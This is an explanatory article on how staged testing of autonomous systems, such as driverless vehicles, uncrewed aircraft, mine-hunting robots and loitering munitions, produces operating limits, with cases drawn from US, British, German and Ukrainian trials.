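# How test results set limits on what autonomous systems may do

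## What is an autonomous system, and what counts as a limit derived from testing?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions for some period without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, uncrewed boats and some missiles. Before such a machine enters service, engineers, independent testers and future users test it in stages, from simulations and closed ranges to conditions close to real use. The tests usually reveal some things the machine does badly and leave others untested. The authority in charge can then reject the machine, send it back for repair, or let it into service under conditions, such as operating only on certain roads, by day, or with a person watching. An *operational constraint* (also called a restriction or limit) is a binding condition of this kind on where, when, how fast, against what or under whose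 supervision a system may act on its own.

Civil regulators and armed forces both set such limits. Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense, which has published its procedures in unusual detail.

### Automatic, semi-autonomous and autonomous

An *automatic* machine gives a fixed response to a trigger. A pressure mine, for example, goes off when anything heavy enough presses on it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government testers, excludes automatic systems that run without complex rules.

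For weapons, the next boundary depends on who picks the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive governing these weapons, defines a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular tank fits this definition, even though it steers itself. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. One example is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee, says the gun can detect, track and engage targets once the crew has put it in automatic mode. Even if a sailor is watching and can stop it, the Department of Defense counts such a weapon as autonomous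 and calls it "operator-supervised".

The same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile with a radar that can detect and classify vehicles by itself. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists its settings, including the target position, the points where the search starts and stops, and self-destruct. If a crew picks out one column of tanks and draws the search area tightly around it, that column is a specific target group in American terms, and the missile is semi-autonomous. If the crew instead sends the missile into an area to hit whatever tanks are there, people have chosen only a class of target, and the missile is working autonomously.

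Governments have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous system. Watts noted that British doctrine, since withdrawn, described the Phalanx as "automated". Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, pointed out that the British description of an autonomous system includes human oversight while the basic American one does not. According to Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, international talks in Geneva have often stalled on the same problem because some states insist on a broad definition and others on a narrow one. The Lords committee proposed definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, but ministers rejected them in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. The definition was still unsettled in July 2026, when Tan, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons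 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. For a tester, the label matters less than a list of what the machine does without human direction.

That list can change from minute to minute. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of an imaginary driverless ground vehicle that navigates clear roads without oversight. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator takes it through the roadworks, and then it resumes driving itself. Testers say a person is *in the loop* when the system recommends an action and the person must approve or reject it, *on the loop* when the person supervises and steps in only if something looks wrong, and *out of the loop* when the system runs without oversight. One machine may move between all three during a single trip, so testers also have to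 examine the handovers, including the case where the system calls for a human and nobody answers.

### Autonomy and AI

The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy from AI, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In its usage, autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one means of getting the task done. The imaginary vehicle could use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, to interpret its camera images, and hand-written rules to plan its route. It could also be autonomous without any machine learning. Software that reads X-ray images may be very good AI, but it does not act physically on anything.

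Testers can score an AI component by itself, for instance by counting how many pedestrians it recognises in a set of pictures, but they judge an autonomous system by whether the whole machine does its job in realistic surroundings. The Department of Defense compares this with testing an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a separate subsystem and then in flight as part of the aircraft. A component that recognises pedestrians correctly in pictures may still do so half a second too late for the vehicle to brake in time.

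### Testing, fielding and the operating envelope

*Developmental testing* takes place during design, to find out whether the system works as specified and where it breaks. *Operational testing* comes later, when ordinary users try a near-final system in realistic conditions. These conditions can include the support around the system as well as terrain and weather. For the cybersecurity part of operational testing, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and a representative environment, which may extend to maintainers, training, support documents and the help desk. Since December 2024, operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems have also had a separate manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

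An *operator trial* is any exercise in which the people who will use a system try it and report on it, whether or not the exercise counts as formal operational testing. One example would be a week in which a platoon takes a prototype robot through a training village.

*Fielding* means giving a system to ordinary users for real use, and the civil equivalent is *deployment*. The Department of Defense treats a weapon as fielded if it is supplied for operational use rather than for testing, exercises or experiments, regardless of how it was bought. A prototype sent to a unit for real missions is therefore a fielded weapon.

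Test results define the *operating envelope*, the set of conditions in which a system has been shown or approved to work. For road vehicles, the usual term is *operational design domain*. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, testing should establish when a system performs effectively, when it is ineffective or unsafe, and when its performance is uncertain. A *finding* is a documented failure, weakness or gap in evidence, so an authority may restrict a system that has never failed, for example because nobody has tested it in snow.

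### Kinds of restriction

Most limits take one of a few forms. The weather, speed and withheld-task examples in the table are invented for illustration. The others come from actual policies, experiments or operations.

| What the restriction governs | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | A Brimstone missile searches for vehicles only between a set start point and a set stop point. |
| Time and duration | US policy requires an autonomous weapon to finish an engagement within the period its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. |
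| Weather and light | A delivery drone may fly only in daylight and dry weather. |
| Speed | A driverless shuttle may not exceed 25 km/h. |
| Type of target | Under US policy, certain supervised defensive weapons may select and engage equipment, such as incoming missiles, but may not do the same to people without a further senior approval. |
| Machines per operator | One operator flies one aircraft. Barrie and colleagues report that US Air Force experiments with one person directly controlling several drones proved impractical. |
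| Human approval before an action | Over Syria and Iraq, the rules required visual identification of a target before a Brimstone launch. |
| A mode switched off | In Afghanistan, crews could not use Brimstone's self-guiding mode. |
| A task withheld | A supply truck may follow a convoy but may not reverse near people on foot. |

Several limits often apply together. The drone in the table might also need a human observer and a fixed route. An operator who wants to fly it at dusk would have to get one of the limits changed, and the others would still apply.

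### Limits from tests and limits from rules

You can't tell from the wording of a restriction where it came from. A ban on night flights might follow from a trial in which a drone's camera lost sight of the landing pad in the dark, or it might come from a town's noise rules. If it came from the trial, the limit is test-derived because it rests on a finding, and the operator can get it loosened by fixing the fault or producing better evidence. Improving the camera would not loosen a ban based on noise.

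Military limits divide in the same way. The Department of Defense requires commanders to use autonomous weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. It separately requires them to follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and *rules of engagement*, the orders governing when and how a military may use force. Ethical commitments can also impose limits. Barrie and colleagues record that Britain told a UN expert group it did not intend to develop systems that could use lethal force without human involvement. No trial result could satisfy or break that kind of commitment.

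The Brimstone missile was subject to a rule-derived limit. FlightGlobal reported in June 2008 that it was conceived for use against massed formations of enemy armour. It was a "fire-and-forget" weapon, which meant the crew could turn away after launch while the missile's radar guided it to a target. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, it reached the Royal Air Force in March 2005. By then British forces were fighting insurgents who moved among civilians. The rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, which made the self-guiding weapon unusable, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*. The missile worked as its designers had intended, but they had planned for a different kind of war, and neither FlightGlobal nor Defense Media Network attributes the problem to a failed trial.

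In response, the RAF had the missile modified under an urgent operational requirement, a fast route for buying equipment needed in a current war. Engineers added a second seeker that homes in on a laser spot, so a person could keep the laser on the chosen target while the missile flew. The modified version entered service in 2008. It kept the radar mode, and the manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017), lists fire-and-forget as an available mode.

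Permission to use Brimstone's radar-guided mode changed with the war and the target. The RAF used it over Libya in September 2011. In the British government announcement *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, Major General Nick Pope said that aircraft had until then fired the missile singly, guided by laser, in Afghanistan and Libya. This time NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles, and the Tornados fired about two dozen missiles in a radar-guided salvo. Pope cited no new test, only the target, which looked much more like the one the missile was built for. Later, over Syria and Iraq, the mode was ruled out again. UST Media explained that the rules required positive visual identification and lock-on before launch, which precluded any use of the missile's "rudimentary autonomy". In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air power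 analyst Justin Bronk described the first Brimstone variant, which experts believe Britain supplied to Ukraine, as able to find and destroy vehicles within a grid that its operators assign.

The separation is less clean than this suggests. Defense Media Network notes that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents have much the same radar signature. That is a limitation of the sensor that a trial could measure, and it probably influenced whoever wrote the rules. But a sharper radar would not have lifted the restriction by itself, because the rule called for a human observer and someone with authority over the rules would still have had to change them.

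Brimstone 3, a newer missile in the same family, provides a contrast because its limit comes directly from testing and has nothing to do with autonomy. In 2026 the RAF was preparing to arm Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft, with the missile. Trials of whether it separates safely from the aircraft finished in the United States in June, and further British testing followed in August. Allison reported in the *UK Defence Journal* that the missile still could not enter operational use from Protector, because analysts had to work through the trial data before anyone could issue the clearances.

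### Why testers prefer a narrow approval

A simple pass or fail would be easier to administer. The trouble is that a pass covers conditions nobody has tried. Five factors, say light, rain, terrain, traffic and radio interference, with ten settings each, already make 100,000 combinations, and a real environment has many more than five. In its *Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems**

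, an overview page, the Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI-enabled systems.

A fail verdict has its own drawback, because it also rules out the tasks the machine does well. A truck that handles open roads reliably but roadworks badly is still useful on open roads. Similarly, the Department of Defense says that minimising failures in weapons means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, rather than getting the risk as low as possible by never engaging a target.

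A narrow approval lets the authority permit what the evidence supports. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a version of this, *task-based certification*, in which a system earns approval for one task at a time, much as human trainees earn their qualifications. Testers withhold certification for any task where the system has not yet proved trustworthy enough. Users can start using the system for approved tasks sooner, and testers can use each later test to check something specific, such as whether the truck can now cope with roadworks.

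Realistic test scenarios are slow and expensive to build, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that judging a complex task can be somewhat subjective. A narrow approval protects people only while the machine operates within its limits. If a truck is approved only for clear roads, the truck or its supervisor needs a reliable way to recognise when the road ahead is no longer clear.

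## How is an autonomous system tested in stages before it is fielded?

To get approval for even one task, such as driving a supply truck on clear roads, a team usually starts by testing the system on a computer with stored data and ends by testing it with ordinary users in real surroundings. Early tests are cheap and nobody gets hurt when the machine fails, so testers can run thousands of them. Later tests are slower and more dangerous, but they include conditions the early ones left out, such as mud, tired operators and radio interference. When engineers find a fault on a test range, they often go back to the simulator and then have to repeat some of the stages with the corrected software.

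### Testing a learned model on data it has not seen

Many autonomous systems contain machine-learning *models*, which are software trained for a task such as spotting vehicles in camera images. Testers first score each model by itself. Two common measures are *precision*, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose a set of images contains 100 vehicles and the model reports 90, of which 81 are correct. Its precision is 81/90, or 90%, and its recall is 81/100, or 81%. For a delivery robot that must detect pedestrians, missing a person is much worse than stopping for a shadow, so testers would care most about recall.

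These figures mean little if the model was trained on the same images used to test it. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing therefore separates four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model, with real data, artificial data or both | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting the settings that control the learning | Developers, with access for testers |
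| Test | Measuring what the model can and can't do once the learning is complete | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measuring how the model performs in realistic operational conditions, including unfamiliar ones | Testers only |

The validation data come from the same population as the training data, and the test data may too. If all three sets came from one desert base in summer, a model could do well on each of them and still fail in snow. The independent test set is meant to catch such failures. It shares no items with the other three, and testers base it on existing scenarios, such as those the military uses for defence planning. It mixes familiar kinds of input with new ones and allows for false or faulty readings.

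Testers keep this last set from the developers because people can fit a model to a test without meaning to. If a company tests 20 versions of a model on the same 200 images, and each version would be right 90% of the time in the long run, the best will score about 94% on average by chance alone, assuming their mistakes are independent. The company will probably pick that version and report its score. Developers can also look at the images the model got wrong and fix those particular errors. Neither can happen with images they have never seen. The protection weakens if testers send back detailed results after every attempt, which is one reason to keep adding new material, as the manual suggests.

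A good score at this stage applies only to the trained version of the component that was tested. Training twice on the same data can produce different models. Engineers may also compress a model to fit the vehicle's onboard computer. According to the manual, testers should consider whether the compression has affected the model.

The manual also concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error, until testing methods for it mature. Fixed datasets work well for software that labels pictures but less well for software that steers, because steering changes what the software sees next.

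### Searching for failures in simulation

In a simulator, the software acts and an artificial world responds. Testers can crash a simulated truck a thousand times overnight, but they can't try every combination of conditions, so they have to choose which ones to test.

One way to choose test conditions is *boundary search*, in which a program looks for the conditions where performance changes quickly. For example, a simulated drone might land safely in 99 of 100 attempts in a wind of 6 metres per second, in 97 at 8, and in only 40 at 10. Testers would learn little from more runs at 6, so the program concentrates on winds between 8 and 10, then varies other conditions in that range, such as the drone's load. A related method, outlier search, uses statistics to find individual results far from the usual pattern. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends both methods for finding where a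 system is safe and effective and for choosing which conditions to try in the real world. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated gusts are too gentle, the drone's real limit might be 7 metres per second.

*Failure path testing* starts from a possible breakdown and traces the events that lead to it. Testers feed the system bad inputs, cut its network connection or use up its memory, then check whether it reports the fault, records it and recovers. If it can't recover, it should go to its *fallback*, a safe action such as stopping, returning or handing over to a person. A tester might freeze the supply truck's camera image while the wheels keep turning. The truck should detect that the image has stopped changing and pull over.

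The Department of Defense advises testers to automate these checks and repeat them after every software change. This is part of *regression testing*, which confirms that a change has not broken something that used to work. Complex software has too many failure paths to list, and the method can raise false alarms or miss faults that don't appear immediately.

### Mixing real and simulated parts

Testers can next put real equipment into a partly artificial situation. The Pentagon calls this *live, virtual and constructive* testing. The live part is real equipment, people and places. The virtual part is simulated equipment, often with a person at the controls, such as a pilot in a flight simulator. The constructive part is computer models, such as a hundred enemy drones that exist only as software. The Pentagon advises teams to begin mostly with constructive elements and add the others as the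 system matures.

An uncrewed aircraft could then fly over an empty range while its computer receives radar tracks of simulated aircraft. The engine, the weather and the radio link are real, but there is no risk of colliding with the simulated aircraft. The Department of Defense also wants testers to use the method to explore how a damaged or degraded system behaves, which would be risky with everything real. The method can't test the simulated parts well. A clean simulated radar track, for example, may be much easier to follow than a real one that flickers and disappears behind a hill. Connecting the real and simulated parts also takes specialist skills, and a delay between them could look like a fault in the autonomy.

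### Trying the software in a substitute machine

New software and a new vehicle are hard to test together, because when something goes wrong, it isn't clear which one caused it. Testers can avoid this by first putting the software into a *surrogate platform*, a vehicle whose behaviour they already know well.

The guidebook describes a possible series of surrogates for testing aircraft software. The software runs first in simulated physics, then on a small, cheap uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then on a converted fighter, and finally on the aircraft that will go into service. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply position and speed data to the software. Each step puts more money at risk, so it makes sense to find crude mistakes early, when a crash costs little. But results from one aircraft may not carry over to the next. A program that has learned to turn a light drone could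 turn a heavy jet too late, and test flights in the drone would not reveal this problem.

### The X-62A, a fighter flown by learned software

The most expensive surrogate in that series is the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. From 2022 the school used it to test machine-learning software with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The project, Air Combat Evolution, focused on dogfighting, which is close combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), the military had until then used autonomy in flight for predictable tasks with known rules, such as pulling a jet up before it hits the ground.

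The work began in simulators, where AI *agents*, programs that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres, won all five fights against human pilots. But the agents had not yet learned to obey the rules for combat training or safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The five wins are therefore weak evidence about real flying, because an agent that ignores how much force the wings can withstand can make turns that a careful pilot would not.

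The project ran separate tests to look for clues about whether pilots trusted the AI, as I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* explains. Test pilots flew two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while sensors in the cockpit measured their physical responses.

In early December 2022 the developers loaded their agents into the X-62A and flew it several times over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights. That month it flew for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot, sometimes starting from a disadvantage. The team began with defensive manoeuvres to build confidence that the software was safe, and only then let it attack. The two jets flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other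 at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. They monitored its systems, switched between agents to compare them, and could disengage the AI and fly the aircraft themselves. According to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), machine learning had previously been off limits because of its high risk and the lack of independent control. The safety pilots supplied that control but never had to use it during the dogfights. In uncrewed machines, *runtime assurance*, a separate and simpler monitor of the autonomous software, can do a similar job.

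The flights showed that testers could safely try learned software in a dangerous kind of flying, which was the programme managers' stated aim. The flights showed much less about how reliable the software was. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so no single version flew all of them. Officials also declined to say how often the AI had beaten the human pilot. A safety pilot makes a test like this possible, but each takeover would have cut short the event that testers wanted to study, and they would have had to work out what the software would have done next.

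Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. The flight did not mean the software was ready for service. The month before, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, had warned that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, 2024).

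Officials expected the lessons to carry over to collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. They have no cockpit for a safety pilot, so a person can intervene only remotely, over a radio link that can fail.

### Experiments and operator trials

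In *experimentation testing*, the team puts an early system into realistic conditions to find out what it does, rather than to pass or fail it. Formal requirements may not exist yet, so the Department of Defense suggests objectives that begin with "Explore the …". The team can change how it judges success during testing, and is expected to record the technical risks it accepts. Its report should answer the experiment's question and may recommend more research or bringing in operational testers.

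The freedom to change criteria during an experiment is useful when nobody knows what a machine is good for. An experiment can reveal that a robot gets stuck in ditches before anyone has written a requirement about ditches. But its results are weaker evidence for a specific limit. The Department of Defense warns that data from a few conditions may be biased or incomplete, and a team that changes its criteria partway through can't easily compare earlier runs with later ones.

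Operator trials are often exploratory, with users who did not build the system and who have other tasks to do while operating it.

### The Fort Bragg breaching trials

US Army engineers ran a trial of this sort at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August 2026. The task was *breaching*, or opening a path through mines, wire and other obstacles so that troops can attack through it. According to *The US Army goes into the breach — without soldiers* (Sampson, 2026), the Army assumes it could lose half the force assigned to a deliberate breach. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to send machines, even ones that often break down.

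The 20th Engineer Brigade managed the event, and soldiers worked beside engineers from the companies that made the equipment. It was part of the Sandhills Project, which the Army began in late 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*. *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project* (Hernandez, 2026) describes an earlier event, in June 2026, that focused on securing the data links and networks the machines need. At another earlier event, the Army's C5ISR Center collected data from real targets to make the mine-detection algorithm it was developing more robust, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project*. Field trials can therefore supply data for the first stage of testing as well as follow it.

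Before the trial, Roaten described the main equipment in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*. Four Ford F-250 pickup trucks had self-driving software from Forterra, and two of them carried Edda, a remotely operated shotgun turret made by 9 Mothers for shooting down small drones. The turret tracks drones by sound and camera, but a person has to authorise the shot. The soldiers also had Bumblebee V2 drones, launched from a small shipping container, and software from Safe Pro AI that searches aerial images for mines.

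*XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026), an Army news story, describes tests on separate lanes of the range. On one, soldiers drew routes on a screen and sent the trucks along them to make the breach. On another, a truck-mounted turret shot down drones within seconds, and a separate vehicle supported the breach with a *line charge*, a long explosive that a rocket pulls across the obstacle before it goes off. In Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026), a reporter at the range also describes seeing the turret destroy two flying targets and the line charge explode.

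Allums mentions that the project collected feedback from soldiers but doesn't report what they said. The project's operations officer called the result "a 'fight-tonight' capability". Neither Allums nor Axios gives the number of runs, how many failed, or how often a soldier had to take control. Their accounts are good evidence that the machines could do the task on a range with their makers nearby, but they aren't enough to determine how fast a truck may safely drive or how many trucks one soldier can supervise.

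Users were more specific after a similar trial at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division sent dozens of drones and two ground robots against a mock defensive position. Five waves of five drones attacked it or dropped smoke, and then the ground robots brought up 28-pound explosive charges to open the wire. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, called the breach a success in Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026), but also named two problems:

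- One soldier per drone used too many people, and when the brigade tried one soldier for three drones in a separate exercise, it "didn't work that well".
- The ground robots needed to be more robust so that they wouldn't get stuck on different types of terrain. Bell also thought his soldiers needed more practice at driving them.

Both problems could lead to limits on use, such as one drone per operator or no robots on rough ground, but they could also be temporary. By June, one of Bell's companies was testing swarm technology in Montana, and a single operator could fly three to five drones with fewer problems.

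In the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*, a soldier in the 36th Engineer Brigade described how soldiers and vehicles already share the driving. The soldier gives a vehicle a GPS point and it usually drives there by itself, but the soldier takes over with a controller when the ground gets too narrow or difficult. This is in effect an informal operating envelope, and it depends on the soldier noticing in time that the ground has become too difficult.

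Formal operational testing has to turn impressions like these into measurements. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers have to measure how often a system does its task correctly, how often it does something nobody intended, and how quickly it responds. They also have to find out whether users can predict what it will do, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they can recognise odd behaviour and react to it. The users' instructions need testing too, and a trial with company engineers on hand is a poor test of them because soldiers can ask the engineers for help instead.

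After Fort Bragg, the Sandhills robotic breaching equipment was due to go through further assessments and then a combined-arms exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in autumn 2026. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that four companies are building prototypes for a separate Army programme for autonomous breaching, with an assessment planned for early 2027.

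### Limited deployment and monitoring after fielding

Fielding a few prototypes can reveal what even a good exercise leaves out. The first Sandhills project produced the Lancer, an uncrewed ground vehicle based on a Polaris utility vehicle, and the United States donated its breaching vehicles to Ukraine in 2025. They had no protection against the small attack drones that are widespread on that front. Command Sergeant Major Corey Wilkens of the 20th Engineer Brigade told Roaten that the experience convinced the engineers that the vehicle needed such protection. This led to the shotgun turrets at Fort Bragg, and in August 2026 the project used a counter-drone system for the first time.

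The Lancer's weakness may not have been a fault in its autonomy. A truck may follow its route perfectly and still be useless if a cheap drone can destroy it on the way, and tests that score only the driving won't reveal that. Civil regulators also use small deployments to gather evidence, for example by issuing permits for driverless cars in stages, but failures at this stage can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. A handful of machines may also run for months without meeting a rare but disastrous combination of conditions.

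Testing has to continue after general fielding. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, complete testing beforehand is often impossible because the uses are so complex, and many of the most serious failures happen very rarely. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving has only about a 1% chance of occurring during a 1,000-hour test programme. In a fleet of 500 trucks that each drive 10 hours a day, it would occur about once every 20 days.

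Once a system is fielded, the guidebook recommends logging its performance, collecting reports from users and running regular tests in realistic scenarios. It also recommends *red teams*, groups assigned to attack the system or make it fail. The Department of Defense manual requires managers to decide in advance what will trigger a new round of testing. Testers must also watch for *data drift*, a gradual change that makes the inputs less like the model's training data. For instance, a road-following model trained in summer could get worse as leaves and then snow cover the lane markings.

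Under the manual, testers should also support ways of responding, such as automatic alerts, a means of disengaging the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. This takes people, money and access to the machines' data, which can be hard to arrange in a war, where a vehicle's records may be destroyed with it.

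## What failures do trials find, and why do they appear there?

Most failures found in trials are mundane, such as battery fires, frozen software and dropped radio links. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent testing office, reports to Congress each year on weapons of every kind, most of which have little or no autonomy. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office found that only four of 11 systems could fully carry out their missions, and that three of 13 were *suitable*, a rating that covers reliability, safety and training. Over the previous nine years, about half the systems had passed on each count, but the 2025 numbers are too small to prove that weapons are getting worse. The recurring causes of failure include immature software, poor reliability, weak network connections, and inadequate training and manuals.

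Testers need to know what caused a failure, because the cause determines what to repair and what kind of limit would help in the meantime. A camera that fails in fog calls for a weather limit, whereas a radio that fails behind hills calls for a limit on range or terrain. Outsiders often learn that a system crashed but not why.

### Perception outside the training data

A learned model can fail on anything unlike its training examples, and a trial may not reveal how badly if it lacks those things too. This happened with Knifefish, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that the US Navy developed to survey shallow water for mines. After the crew recovers the vehicle, machine-learning software searches its sensor data to help identify mines.

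In May 2019 Navy operators ran 12 missions with Knifefish, an unmanned underwater vehicle, near the entrance to Boston harbour. They ran six in each of two areas, against stand-ins for foreign mines. According to DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV*, both areas resembled the places where the developers had trained and tuned the software. The trial used only a few types of mine, all of which the developers had already worked with. It therefore produced no data on whether Knifefish could detect other types or tell a mine from harmless clutter on the seabed. DOT&E also couldn't fully assess how well it found buried mines at different depths.

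These findings are gaps in evidence, but they matter as much as a failure would. Suppose the software finds 90% of mines and mistakes 5% of mine-like rocks for mines. In a channel with 10 mines and 100 such rocks, it would typically report 9 mines and 5 rocks. With 1,000 rocks, it would report the same 9 mines and 50 rocks, and the crew would spend most of its time investigating rocks. If a trial didn't measure clutter, nobody can tell from its results which case to expect.

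Knifefish also had ordinary faults. Hardware failures ended two missions early and other faults delayed data analysis, so the system missed the Navy's reliability threshold. DOT&E concluded that it needed further development.

The Navy approved initial production anyway in August 2019, according to NAVSEA's *US Navy’s Knifefish UUV Program Achieves Milestone C* (2019), five months before DOT&E completed its full classified report. Pentagon auditors had already warned, in the DoD Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Navy Surface Mine Countermeasure Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (Knifefish)*, that the Navy could spend another $751.5 million on a vehicle that might not perform as planned. In a larger trial in August 2022, crews checked that they could launch, recover and operate an early version alongside other uncrewed craft. Navy Times' *US Navy declares its mine countermeasures suite ready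 for operations* (2023) reports that by May 2023 the Navy had decided to pause purchases while it worked on improvements. In fiscal 2024 it dropped Knifefish from the mine-hunting equipment planned for its littoral combat ships, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. DOT&E doesn't give a reason, so the 2019 findings may not have been decisive.

A narrow approval would not have helped much here, because a navy can't choose which mines its enemy lays. It would help more with a robot truck, which an army can keep off muddy roads.

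Sometimes testers can't evaluate one of a machine's main tasks. The MQ-4C Triton, an uncrewed Navy reconnaissance aircraft, is designed in large part to intercept signals. The Navy planned to start formal operational testing in January 2023, but DOT&E didn't approve the plan because faults in the interception equipment ruled out realistic tests. Three years later, DOT&E still described the aircraft's effectiveness at this task as unknown, although the Navy had since fielded several new versions.

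### Planning errors and unexplained crashes

In a planning error, the system perceives its surroundings correctly and then chooses a bad action. A boat might detect a buoy and steer around the wrong side of it. Clear public cases from trials are scarce. Engineers need the machine's internal records of what it detected and decided to identify a planning error, since witnesses see only that it went the wrong way.

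The trials of Virtus illustrate the difficulty. Virtus is a *loitering munition*, a drone that can circle while it looks for a target and then dives into it. In October 2025 its maker Stark, a German company founded in 2024, took four of the drones to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, and launched two. Both missed their targets "considerably", according to an unnamed source in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. One battery caught fire, although accounts differ on whether this happened in the air or on impact. Participants faced 35°C heat and torrential rain, but two other German companies, Helsing and ARX Robotics, completed their demonstrations, according to The Jerusalem Post.

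Days earlier, Virtus had failed twice in a trial in Germany. Witnesses told the Financial Times that one drone strayed from its path, had a battery fire and came down among trees, The Jerusalem Post reports. The drone may have planned a bad route or lost track of its position, or the fire may have damaged its controls. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the witnesses' accounts aren't enough to tell which is right.

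Stark replied that both exercises were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Both accounts could be true if most of those flights did not end in a strike.

The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, responded by testing more. In their October comparison at the Munster training area, Helsing's HX-2 drone reportedly hit its target in 17 of 17 launches, while Stark's Virtus missed twice. The Bundeswehr later announced that all the participating manufacturers had scored direct hits in the tests, and the results were good enough to begin buying, according to UNITED24 Media. By January 2026 the defence ministry planned to order €300 million worth of drones from each of Helsing and Stark, despite Stark's two misses. The ministry passed over Rheinmetall, a much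 larger arms company, because it had not produced a working demonstrator, as DroneXL (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

Germany also divided the purchase into steps. Virtus completed trials with live warheads in late August 2026 and the HX-2 followed in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The firm orders at that stage covered only qualification, the process of proving that a weapon meets its requirements, and mass-production orders had to wait, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The procurement office still expected first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year, according to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026).

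### Lost communications

The HX-2's results at Munster looked excellent, but the drone had more trouble at the front in Ukraine. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that Russian *jamming*, which drowns out radio signals with noise, disrupted the link between the drone and its operator. It also reports mechanical problems with the launch catapult. The drones lacked some of the promised AI functions. A missing function and a jammed radio can make each other worse, because a drone that can't follow a target by itself depends more on its operator.

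Much of this came from an internal German defence ministry presentation, dated 20 November 2025, about tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Bloomberg obtained the presentation, and Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) summarises the story. Zona Militar reports the most damaging figure, that only 25% of the drones took off correctly. If that was right, drones that hit their targets on every successful flight would do so in only a quarter of attempts. A hit rate can therefore look very good because the testers left out the drones that never got airborne.

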